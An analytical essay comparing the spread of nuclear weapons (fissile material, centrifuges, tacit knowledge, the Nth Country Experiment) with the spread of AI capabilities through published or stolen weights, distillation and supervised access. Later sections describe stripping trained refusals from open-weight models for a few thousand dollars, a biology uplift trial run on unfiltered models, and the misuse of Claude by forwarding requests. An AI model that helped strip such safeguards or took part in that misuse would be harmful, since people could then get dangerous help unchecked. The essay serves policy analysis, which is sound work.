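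However, cost is an imperfect measure of difficulty. All the scientific work took only 8 percent of the budget, but Ord points out that no amount of money could have produced many more first-rate physicists before the war ended. The implosion design depended on a few exceptional people, so talent may have been as scarce as factories in 1945.

A country can copy another's bomb design, as the Soviet Union did, but it still needs its own source of fissile material. Soviet spies could learn how the plant in Tennessee worked, but that plant produced nothing for the Soviet Union. Every new nuclear state therefore had to pay for its own plants or persuade someone to supply them.

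Later states could build a bomb for less than the United States spent. The United States was in a hurry, so it pursued plutonium and several methods of uranium enrichment at once in case some of them failed. The uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs, so a country that started later could choose plutonium. Even the American project's cost was modest for a great power at war, at about nine days of US military spending. But the project employed 125,000 people at its peak, almost one in every thousand Americans, and few other countries in the 1940s could have spared the labour or the electricity.

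### The Soviet wait for plutonium

The Soviet Union had a full description of the American plutonium bomb by October 1945 and tested a copy in August 1949. It spent most of that time getting uranium and turning it into plutonium.

In 1943 the Soviet project had only a couple of tonnes of uranium. Soviet mines produced about 15 tonnes in 1945, still far short of the 50 or so that a graphite reactor needed. At the end of the war, Soviet and American teams raced to seize Germany's uranium, much of which German forces had taken from Belgium after it was mined in the Belgian Congo. The uranium the Soviets captured filled part of the gap, and Kurchatov said it brought forward the first plutonium reactor by about a year.

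The Soviet Union started a small experimental reactor near the end of 1946 and a production reactor in June 1948. By the time the first plutonium metal was ready in mid-1949, Soviet scientists had had the design for more than three years. They tested the bomb that August, only a few months later.

They also tried to enrich uranium, but the country could not build an equivalent of Oak Ridge or supply enough electricity to run one. Fissile material does not account for the whole delay, since other work, such as checking the stolen figures and developing the explosives, also took time. But that work could proceed while the reactors were being built, and the reactors took longest. This case is the best single piece of evidence for premise 2.

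### The ore monopoly

The American and British governments had hoped to make the wait much longer. From 1942, American officials negotiated secretly for uranium from the Belgian Congo, India, Brazil and elsewhere. By the end of the war, the United States and Britain controlled about 90 percent of the world's high-grade ore. For a few years uranium was largely *excludable*, meaning that whoever controlled the supply could withhold it from others.

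Ord explains why this could not last. High-grade ore is rare, but low-grade ore is plentiful, and a government that wants a bomb badly enough will pay the extra cost of mining it. Stalin's government mined low-grade ore, partly with prison labour, and also took over deposits in Eastern Europe. The uranium available to the Soviet programme rose from about 15 tonnes in 1945 to nearly 1,300 tonnes in 1949, and about three-fifths of the 1949 supply came from East Germany. Prospectors later found large deposits inside the Soviet Union.

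The attempt to control the supply of uranium ore probably slowed the Soviet programme, since Kurchatov estimated that captured German uranium saved it a year. After the 1940s, ore was no longer scarce, but few countries could enrich uranium or make plutonium from it.

### Cheap enrichment

The ability to enrich uranium also became less scarce. The Manhattan Project tried the gas centrifuge, a machine that spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift outwards, but gave up because the machines kept breaking down. After the war, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States got it to work. Ord describes their changes as relatively minor and the result as about 50 times more efficient than other methods.

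American officials saw the danger early. In 1954 the United States forbade a company in occupied Germany to sell centrifuges to Brazil, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2015). Brazil still had some by 1960. In 1957 officials brought Gernot Zippe to Washington. Zippe was an Austrian scientist who had worked on the Soviet centrifuge as a prisoner, and his account showed how far the Soviet programme had come.

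The US Atomic Energy Commission then had one of its contractors, Union Carbide, estimate how quickly other countries could follow. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) reproduces its estimates. Union Carbide wrote in February 1960 that it would "not be too difficult" to build a small secret plant that could supply a few weapons. It thought a highly industrial country such as West Germany or Sweden would need about five years, Israel or Brazil six and a half, and Egypt or Cuba eight, with outside help. In 1964 it lengthened these estimates to eight or nine years, though it expected a country that knew about American work to be quicker.

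R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT who once advised the US State Department, told MIT News' *3 Questions* that technology stopped being a real barrier during the 1970s and 1980s. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge of 1960s design without foreign help, and that a secret programme would be extremely hard to detect. Kemp counted 14 countries that acquired centrifuges with minimal staff and technology, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014).

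*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes a passage from Kemp that shows how much enrichment had changed. The wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge employed 12,000 people at its peak and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a few engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that would fit in a school cafeteria and enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. In 2014, such a plant might have cost as little as $20 million. The fall in cost is enormous, even though the comparison somewhat exaggerates it because the government built the Oak Ridge plant to supply an arsenal.

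Iraq is a reason not to take Kemp's conclusion too far. Davis and Kay, writing in Physics Today after a year of UN inspections, estimated that Iraq's secret programme between 1981 and 1991 was worth $5 billion to $10 billion and employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. The inspectors also found European centrifuge technology and plans for an implosion bomb. Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War ended the effort. Kemp suggests that Iraq's institutions may have held it back, as Libya's did, because a state has to know how to run a research programme. That is compatible with premise 2, because Iraq lacked fissile material, and poor management may well be the reason.

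### Khan's customers

In the mid-1970s the Pakistani technologist A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge blueprints from a Dutch plant belonging to Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company. Pakistan bought parts abroad and built a secret enrichment plant at Kahuta. Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. If governments could buy the means of making fissile material, the need for it was no longer much of an obstacle.

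The political scientist Alexander Montgomery disputes this reading in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, arguing that Khan's network slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Khan had stolen incomplete plans for a complicated centrifuge that Urenco had already abandoned. Pakistan took six years to complete its version, whereas countries that developed simpler centrifuges of their own took two years on average. Iran and Libya inherited the same problems.

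The network also exposed its customers, because they all used the same parts and Western intelligence agencies learned what to look for. American and British agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping equipment to Libya, and in 2003 they had a ship intercepted after tracking its cargo from the factory. North Korea did get the bomb, but its first test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan's centrifuges did not make that test happen sooner.

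Montgomery shows convincingly that stolen plans saved much less time than people feared. The claim that the plans slowed the spread of the bomb is harder to accept, because it assumes that the buyers would otherwise have developed simpler centrifuges themselves, which Libya, with its weak institutions, probably would not have done. Pakistan did get its bomb, and centrifuges have since helped North Korea enlarge its stockpile. The Khan affair suggests that by the 1980s a determined government could obtain fissile material, but that it needed years and ran a serious risk of discovery.

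### Kennedy's forecast

In March 1963, when four states had military nuclear capabilities, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. Asterisk traces the warning to a secret study by the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, which named eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. McNamara expected many more to follow, because the cost might fall to between a half and a fifth of what it had been.

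Four of the eight countries built the bomb. China tested one in 1964, Israel secretly built one in 1967, India tested one in 1974, and South Africa later made six warheads, which it dismantled in 1989. Australia, Japan, Sweden and West Germany never built one.

If a lack of fissile material had held countries back, one would expect the opposite result. The four that abstained were wealthy industrial countries, and Union Carbide had used Germany and Sweden as examples of the countries that could enrich uranium soonest. China and India were much poorer. Pakistan and North Korea, which joined the nuclear states later, were not on McNamara's list.

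The timing doesn't fit premise 2 well either. By the end of 1974, within thirty years of the first test, seven countries had carried out a nuclear explosion or built a bomb. In the fifty-odd years since then, only South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have joined them, and South Africa gave up its weapons. According to Kemp, the technical barrier disappeared during this second period. The cost of enrichment fell by more than McNamara had expected, but the number of nuclear states did not rise sharply.

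Kennedy's range was not far off as a forecast of how many countries would be able to build the bomb. Asterisk estimates that about two dozen countries now keep some ability to build nuclear weapons as a hedge. The mistake was to assume that countries able to build a bomb would do so. The British politician Denis Healey stated that assumption in 1960, writing that no country had yet resisted the temptation to make a bomb once it physically could. Only four countries had tested a bomb by then, so he had very few cases to go on.

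The forecasts may also have helped prevent what they predicted. Fear that many countries would get the bomb was one reason the United States and the Soviet Union, otherwise enemies, began to work together against its spread in the mid-1960s. After India's test, the CIA listed ten more countries that might follow, and the main exporters of nuclear technology responded by agreeing on restrictions. Most of the ten did not build a bomb, but this does not show that the CIA was wrong to worry.

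### Why most states stopped

An American guarantee of protection largely explains why West Germany, Japan and Australia did not build a bomb. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Sweden and Switzerland, which were neutral, also considered building one and then dropped the idea. Montgomery attributes all five decisions to the lack of a clear motive to go further. Kemp thinks most capable states are content to know they could build a bomb if they needed one, and value their trade and security ties more than a weapon they have no pressing use for.

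The contribution of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is hard to measure. Its members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, but the countries most interested in acquiring them tended to stay out. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa built their weapons outside the treaty. The low rate of proliferation among members therefore partly reflects who chose to join. The treaty probably did more for countries that were willing to abstain as long as their neighbours did, because it let them reassure one another. Regional agreements served the same purpose, and all 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually joined one.

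The rest risked sanctions or military attack if they sought the bomb. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007, and the United Nations authorised sanctions against Iraq, Iran and North Korea. In Asterisk's view, sanctions had a mixed record in such hard cases, but the threat of them deterred other countries.

All these restraints depended partly on how hard it was to make fissile material. A government that wanted a bomb had to spend years building reactors or enrichment plants, which gave its allies time to offer protection and its enemies time to threaten or attack. Exporters could also withhold specific equipment. If a government could have made a bomb in a few weeks in an ordinary workshop, its rivals might not have found out until it was too late to bargain. The high cost also gave countries with only a mild interest in the bomb a good reason not to pursue it.

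The historical record shows only roughly how much each of these causes mattered in each period. Until the 1960s, getting fissile material was the main obstacle for most countries, and it delayed even the Soviet Union by several years. Since about 1980 it has been a secondary obstacle for any state with a competent industry, and alliances, outside pressure and lack of interest explain most of the restraint. Premise 2 is therefore about half right as an explanation of why only nine states have the bomb today.

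The premise is much stronger for private groups. They have no alliances to protect and have signed no treaties, and some would welcome the notoriety. A group might even manage a design, as young physicists did in the Nth Country Experiment, an American test in the 1960s. Yet no private group is known to have built or acquired a nuclear weapon. The need for fissile material is the most plausible reason, because even a small centrifuge plant takes skilled staff, several years and somewhere to work undisturbed. Unlike states, very few groups have all three.

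The political restraints on states have come under strain. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the bomb as becoming important again in several regions after decades of relative success in preventing its spread. According to a workshop summary from the Center for Global Security Research (2025), part of an American weapons laboratory, doubts about US protection could soon lead one or more allies to build the bomb, and others might follow.

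The war with Iran in 2026 showed that enrichment can still provoke an attack. Matthew Bunn, a Harvard nuclear policy specialist quoted by Russia Matters, thinks the war set back Iran's programme but made Iran want a weapon more. He adds that a few warheads deter little until a country can deliver them and protect them from a first strike, which remains expensive for any state. A rich American ally could probably afford that, and could produce the fissile material within a few years. Its decision on whether to build a bomb would depend mainly on whether it still trusted the United States to defend it.

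## Know-how that documents do not carry

A government with fissile material and a good bomb design still needs people who can turn them into a weapon. Much of what those people know is *tacit knowledge*, practical skill learned by doing, which documents do not convey. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, give the example of riding a bicycle. Most people can do it, but few can explain how, and nobody teaches a child to ride with written instructions.

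*Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, quotes their formal definition. Explicit knowledge is whatever people can put into words or symbols and pass on impersonally, "such as in written documents or computer files". Tacit knowledge is what nobody has put into that form, and perhaps nobody could. A spy cannot photograph it, and a government would not release it by publishing all its secret papers. Tacit knowledge may therefore slow the spread of nuclear weapons, in addition to secrecy and the difficulty of getting fissile material, and the five-premise argument leaves it out.

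### What later bomb programmes had to relearn

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995, reprinted in MacKenzie's 1996 *Knowing Machines*) make the main case that such know-how matters. They begin with Los Alamos, which the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join because designing the bomb would be easy once the plutonium was available. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Part of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on site, but much came from engineering work that the physicists had expected to be routine.

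MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that computer models could not replace the judgement they had acquired by working beside experienced colleagues and seeing how tests turned out. Many of them had a motive to say so, because they were arguing against a ban on nuclear testing. But the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgement, and the laboratories' computer specialists, who had more reason to praise the models, did not claim that the models were enough.

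The rest of the evidence comes from later bomb programmes, which all took longer than the first even though they had more to read and knew that a bomb would work. If documents were enough, these programmes should have been quicker.

| Programme | Weapon work began | First test | Years | Help from earlier programmes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Stolen description of the American bomb |
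| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No known design help |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | About 9 | Soviet training and some design notes |
| India | About 1964 | 1974 | About 10 | Uncertain |

Britain had the best start of the later programmes. More than twenty members of its wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos. They had to leave their papers behind, but they wrote a manual from memory, with much help from Fuchs, and set out to copy the Nagasaki bomb. In 1944 British officials had planned a research establishment of fewer than 400 people for reactors and weapons together. By early 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on the weapon. The scientists could list the bomb's components but did not know how to make all of them, and they changed the design twice.

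Missing skill explains only part of the British delay. Other government departments were reluctant to release skilled staff, and Britain had less money than the United States for making plutonium. The team also had to repeat experiments because the numerical results were still at Los Alamos. Those results were explicit knowledge, so copies of them would have made the repeat experiments unnecessary.

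All the times in the table include the years each country spent making fissile material, so, as MacKenzie acknowledges, nobody can tell from them how long the weapon alone would have taken. Engineers can work on the weapon while others build the reactors, as they did in the Soviet Union. Tacit knowledge would therefore matter more to a government or group that bought or stole its fissile material and didn't have to wait for it.

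Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, comes closest to a test of skill alone. When it opened in 1952, it had access to American fissile material and Los Alamos's documents, but relations between the two staffs were poor. Its first two bombs failed in 1953, and a third in 1954 produced less than a tenth of the expected force. Its first success came in March 1955. But Livermore had chosen to try new designs rather than copy old ones, so the failures may have been due to ambition as much as inexperience. Foreign programmes all seem to have succeeded with their first test, most without much contact with experienced designers. A country can evidently relearn the skill by itself if it has enough time and staff.

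Before 1991, Iraq's nuclear weapons programme collected the published literature thoroughly and imported much of the specialised equipment and software it needed. MacKenzie attributes the programme's slow progress largely to a shortage of skilled people, which held back both enrichment and weapon design. This supports Kemp's suggestion that Iraq's own institutions were the obstacle.

MacKenzie compares tacit knowledge to friction, which slows things down without stopping them. People can also learn some of the relevant skills by working in civilian nuclear power or on conventional explosives. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from the atomic to the hydrogen bomb made that step faster than it had, which suggests that a lack of skill slows a country most when it is building its first bomb.

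### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 Livermore began an experiment to find out how far someone could get in designing a nuclear weapon using only public information. The laboratory gave the task to two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates. A third joined in 1965, and one of the original pair left in 1966. They could use the laboratory's computers and anything unclassified. According to the National Security Archive, which has published the declassified parts of the experiment's reports, they communicated with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that nobody could give them hints through facial expressions.

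Managers expected the Nth Country Experiment to take a year, but it took three. The physicists' design was judged credible. One of them later recalled hearing from James Frank, an experienced Livermore weapons designer, that the bomb would have been about as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

The final "test" in April 1967 was hypothetical, and nobody made the parts or handled any plutonium. The physicists assumed that their imaginary country already had the laboratories and factories it needed, along with several hundred people to run them. Britain and Iraq had most of their trouble with this kind of practical work.

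Frank did not think just any three physicists could have done it. These three ranked in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates, and Livermore picked such recruits for their ability to do independent research. It also took the tacit knowledge of experienced weapons designers to judge that the plans would work. A new nuclear state would have no such reviewers, so it would have to trust its own calculations or carry out a real test, which other countries might detect.

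The experiment therefore conflicts less with MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument than it first appears to, because they accept that the general design of an atomic bomb is public knowledge. By 1967 a country with a few very good physicists could probably have produced a design without spies, but it would still have had to learn how to build the weapon.

### Blueprint and product

Training a frontier AI model probably takes tacit knowledge too. Published papers describe the methods, but a team still has to choose its data well, keep thousands of chips working together and notice when a training run is going wrong. People learn much of this on the job and take the skill with them when they change jobs, so a competitor can gain it without obtaining any documents. A competitor that has only a description of a training method is roughly where the Soviet Union was in 1945, except that it can run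 experiments in days or weeks and doesn't have to build a reactor first.

Someone who copies a model's weights does not have to relearn how to build the model. The Soviet Union obtained a blueprint and still had to learn how to build the bomb, whereas a weights file is the finished product. The weights already reflect the developers' skill, so the model works for people who could never have trained it. MacKenzie similarly contrasts copying a computer program, which is much easier than writing one, with re-creating tacit knowledge, which may be as hard as acquiring it the first time.

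A stolen bomb would also be a finished product, but the thief would have only one, whereas a stolen weights file can be copied any number of times while its owner keeps the original. The copies are identical, while bombs built to the same design differ because materials and workers change. A bomb also ages in storage in a way that a weights file does not. Designers at Los Alamos worried that, once testing had stopped and the experienced staff had retired, nobody would be able to say whether an old weapon still worked.

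The skill that the new holder still needs depends on the purpose. One person can run a small open-weight model with free software. The largest models need many chips at once, and running thousands of copies reliably takes engineers who know how to divide the work between machines. Removing a model's safeguards is easy, but teaching it a difficult new ability without damaging the old ones takes skill closer to what the original training required. Building a better successor would take nearly all of the original developer's skill. Someone who copies weights once can therefore match the frontier on that day but may then fall behind.

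The need for these remaining skills slows the spread of AI less than the need for weapons skills slowed the spread of the bomb. Many companies run and adapt AI models for ordinary business reasons, so a state or a rich criminal group can hire people who know how, whereas very few people have ever built a nuclear weapon. A model that writes software well can also help its new holder install and adjust it.

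Whether a model is more like a blueprint or a finished product also depends on what its holder wants to do. For an attack on a computer network, the model can write the software and may be able to carry out much of the attack itself. For a biological or nuclear weapon, it can only give instructions, which someone still has to follow in a laboratory or factory. In that case the model is closer to a blueprint, though it can also answer questions.

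### Can a model teach laboratory skill?

One of the few direct tests of this is a randomised trial in biology, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked in a laboratory on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them safety training but no technical help. Of the participants, 76 could use the internet but not AI, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

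Access to AI made no significant difference to the main result. Four people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five people without it (6.6 percent). There were signs that AI helped in smaller ways. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, against 55 percent of the others, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, the completion rate was higher in the AI group. From all the tasks combined, they estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may also have made success less likely.

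So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect. The result is reasonable evidence that AI in mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists, but poor evidence that it gives no help.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits the idea that people learn manual skills better by watching than by reading. But some of the models' failures did not involve tacit knowledge. In the DNA assembly task, they often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. Better models can correct these factual errors, and Hong and colleagues say that specialised biology models released since the trial make significantly fewer of them.

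The trial also suggests that some skills are less tacit than experts believe. Biologists usually learn to grow cells from a mentor, and the researchers expected most novices to fail, yet more than half of those without AI taught themselves. The participants did have a fully equipped laboratory and materials, which someone with bad intentions would have to obtain. But the models in the trial are now well over a year old, so it is a poor guide to how much the best models of late 2026 could help.

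### AI and secret nuclear programmes

There is less direct evidence for nuclear weapons. Bajema and Zarka (2025) surveyed specialists for *Revolution or Evolution?* because there were few real cases to study. Between 20 and 42 people, mostly from the United States and allied countries, answered each of the main nuclear questions. They broadly agreed that AI speeds up work for experts but does little to bring novices up to their level. It cannot supply uranium or plutonium, or replace experience of working with them. Bajema and Zarka think this could change if AI learns to control capable robots or begins to advance science on its own.

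AI help with the basic design of a nuclear weapon would add little, since three physicists worked one out in the 1960s using a library. AI could make more difference if it helped a government hide an enrichment plant or run one with fewer experts.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) expect AI to reduce the need for tacit knowledge, so that a secret programme could be easier to hide, with fewer specialists and smaller buildings. Montgomery is more sceptical and suggests that states may struggle to absorb AI, as they did with earlier technologies. Allison and Herzog reply that most states will already have people who use AI for commercial work.

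To explore what might follow, they built a mathematical model with two scores, one for how well states can hide a nuclear programme and one for how well others can detect it. Concealment starts at 20 and detection at 50. As AI and other tools improve, concealment rises quickly and then levels off, while detection rises in occasional steps. The gap between the scores determines *q*, the chance that others detect a secret attempt to build a bomb. If *a* is the number of attempts per year, the expected number that go undetected in ten years is

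*R* = ∫ *a*(*t*) × [1 − *q*(*t*)] d*t*, from *t* = 0 to 10,

and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−*R*). The table gives that chance for three speeds of progress in concealment. In the last two columns, states make up to four times as many attempts once hiding becomes much easier.

| Concealment at first doubles every | Ordinary detection | Large early upgrades | Ordinary detection, more attempts | Large upgrades, more attempts |
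|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Allison and Herzog conclude that early investment in detection could contain the risk if AI progresses moderately, but not if it progresses very fast. In that case, they would put more effort into controlling the technology and reducing states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

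The simulation produced these percentages and the contrast between moderate and fast progress, but Allison and Herzog built in the assumption that AI makes secret programmes easier. They describe the model as a way to structure analysis rather than a forecast, and they chose several of its numbers because the values seemed plausible.

Some of the results follow almost directly from those choices. Concealment can reach 120, while detection reaches only 82 even with the large upgrades, so concealment is bound to overtake detection if it improves fast enough. The model also starts by assuming that about ten capable states each have a 0.5 percent chance of trying in any year, which makes one attempt every twenty years. The rise from 33 to 76 percent in the fastest case therefore comes entirely from the assumption that more states would try.

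Allison and Herzog's worry that detection will improve too slowly has a basis in history. Inspectors gained wider powers only after Iraq's secret programme was discovered in 1991, and other improvements also followed crises, whereas commercial demand drives AI forward constantly. But inspectors have mostly looked for the plants that make fissile material, because a government can assemble a weapon in a small laboratory. AI would have to make those plants smaller or harder to recognise for a government to hide a whole programme, and Allison and Herzog say only that it may.

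## What is copied when an AI capability spreads

A government or private group can acquire an AI capability in several ways. Premise 3 covers only one, copying a file, which takes no scarce material. That file contains a model's weights, which a developer may publish or a thief may steal. A rival may also train its own model on another model's answers, learn the research ideas behind that model, or arrive at the same ideas independently.

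| Route | What passes | What the receiver still needs | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | The finished model | Chips to run it | No |
| Stolen weights | The finished model | Chips to run it and knowledge of its structure | Only by finding every copy |
| Distillation | A large sample of the model's answers | A capable model of its own, engineers and chips for training | The developer can stop further collection but cannot recall the answers |
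| Leaked or published ideas | A method | Data, engineers and chips for a full training run | No |
| Independent rediscovery | At most, the knowledge that something works | Everything | There is nothing to undo |

### A terabyte in two hours

Suppose that a model has one trillion parameters, as engineers call the individual numbers in its weights, and that each takes one byte to store. The file is then one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A one-gigabit line carries one billion bits a second, so sending the file takes

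8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 8,000 seconds,

or about 2.2 hours. These round numbers are realistic. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, was already describing frontier models as terabytes in size two years ago, and even a file of three terabytes would take less than seven hours.

Someone who sends a copy of a file still has the original. If everyone with the file passes on one copy every 2.2 hours, a single file becomes 1,024 within a day. By contrast, 25 kg of U-235 is still 25 kg however often it changes hands, and whoever gives it up no longer has it. Guards can search people leaving an enrichment plant, and inspectors can weigh what remains. Copying a file leaves nothing missing, so the owner has to catch the copying as it happens or come across the copy later.

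RAND expects the size of the file to make unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. If a developer limited the connection out of its data centre to a thousandth of the speed in the example, the same terabyte would take about three months to transfer. The file's size no longer offers this protection once the developer publishes it.

### Published weights

Publication gives everyone the finished model at once, and anyone with suitable chips can run it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China jointly reported on American companies that had adopted Chinese open-weight models: Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The committees found that such models attracted companies because they were cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems.

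According to the investigation, as reported in IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. One helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had a commercial agreement with a Chinese developer or had paid one.

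Because the models were not sold, spending figures are a poor measure of how far they have spread. The committees add that users can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. A government would have no reliable way to list everyone who holds a particular open-weight model.

The chairmen compare the models to telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports their warning that removing entrenched models could also take years and cost billions. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system could take six months.

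That is a problem of dependence, which money and time can solve. Airbnb and DoorDash could delete their copies if they had to. Non-proliferation is harder when a holder wants to keep its copy, because nobody can make a hidden copy stop working. The committees mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Such a restriction could keep future models from foreign users, but it would not affect the ones they have already downloaded.

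These companies show how easily open-weight models spread, but not how dangerous the spread is, because customer service is harmless. Some of the same models have dangerous abilities. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September 2026 that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete tools for breaking into computer systems. The developer rated it comparable to Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release.

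### Why the safeguards do not survive

The developer of a closed model usually trains it to refuse dangerous requests and runs separate systems on its own servers that screen requests and look for suspicious accounts. Publishing the weights gives others the model but not those systems, so no one checks the requests when a new holder runs the model on private machines.

The trained refusals are copied with the file, but they consist of the same kind of numbers as everything else the model has learned, and anyone who has the numbers can change them with further training. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost of removing the safeguards from Zhipu's model at "a few thousand dollars in compute". Training a model to refuse therefore protects against casual misuse by people who don't modify it, but does little against a group with a modest budget and someone who knows how to train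 models.

Publication also prevents the developer from correcting mistakes in copies that people have already downloaded. If a closed model turns out to give dangerous help with some task, its developer can fix the fault for every customer at once. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch, and those who want the dangerous help will keep the old one. A licence can forbid misuse, but it can be enforced only against people whom a court can find. The people who posted Meta's LLaMA weights online in 2023 were breaking the model's licence.

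### Access without possession

Supervised access to a closed model also spreads a capability, often to far more people than would run the weights. Customers can use the model to write software or analyse data as soon as they open an account. They do not become holders, because they can use it only while the developer continues to serve them. An ally under American nuclear protection is in a somewhat similar position, since it benefits from weapons that only the United States can use. AI customers have more freedom, because they choose what to ask the model to do.

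According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on abuse of its model Claude, the Chinese company Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as those of its own model, Kimi. It did this almost 300,000 times in one ten-day period. Moonshot was selling an ability it did not have. Anthropic could stop this by closing the accounts involved, which would not have worked if Moonshot had had a copy of Claude's weights.

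Supervision often doesn't stop abuse right away. In another case from the same report, criminals stole a company's access key for AI services and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Closing an account doesn't take back what the user has already obtained, such as stolen data or working software. Supervised access can therefore cause serious harm, but the developer can limit how long the abuse continues and tighten the rules for everyone when it learns of a new kind.

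### Stolen weights

A thief who copies the weights of a closed model gets what everyone would have if the developer had published them. RAND lists only two other things the thief needs: enough compute to run the model, and the model's *architecture*, which is the structure the weights fit into. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

Someone who steals a trained AI model avoids the cost of training it and pays only to run it. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, reportedly cost $78 million to train, while running it cost less than half a cent for about every 750 words, according to RAND. Both figures are out of date.

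By 2024, according to RAND, the weights of one leading model, and perhaps a second, had leaked and could not be recovered. The clear case was LLaMA, which Meta had shared with outside researchers before the leak, so it is weak evidence of how well a developer can protect weights that never leave its own servers.

The best-known conviction for stealing AI secrets involved information about the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models, not model weights. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that a jury found Linwei Ding guilty in January 2026 of taking thousands of pages of this confidential information, including chip blueprints, to benefit two Chinese companies. In August the judge threw out the seven counts of economic espionage for lack of evidence that Ding meant to help the Chinese government,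 but let the seven counts of trade-secret theft stand. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned Ding's business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Ding's papers are more like the plant designs that Russell McNutt passed to Moscow from Oak Ridge than like a stolen bomb. The papers could help a company build better data centres, but the company would still have to build them and then train a model.

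Another case, made public in October 2026, also involved no reported theft of weights. Prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with secretly installing a recording device in a conference room. Officials describe this as an attempt to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI found the device around 30 September and saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). The engineer has pleaded not guilty, the Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November.

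Weights may be less safe than these cases suggest. A thief who copies them leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice, and a developer or government that does find out may keep quiet. The United States learned the extent of Soviet atomic spying only in 1950, about five years after the most important leaks. If a state had copied a frontier model in 2025, the public might well not know yet.

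RAND studied what it would take to protect model weights adequately. It identified 38 ways to attack a developer and defined five levels of security, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the study. RAND also estimated which attacks were feasible for different groups, from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced states. A developer that can keep out criminals may still be unable to keep out a major intelligence service.

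The 2024 essay Situational Awareness cites an unnamed security expert who thought China could probably steal the weights of a very advanced model if it made this its top priority, even after a crash security programme by the developer. The expert thought only something like a government project could reduce the chance to below ten percent. This is one person's estimate in an essay that argues for government involvement, and developers have had two years since then to improve their security.

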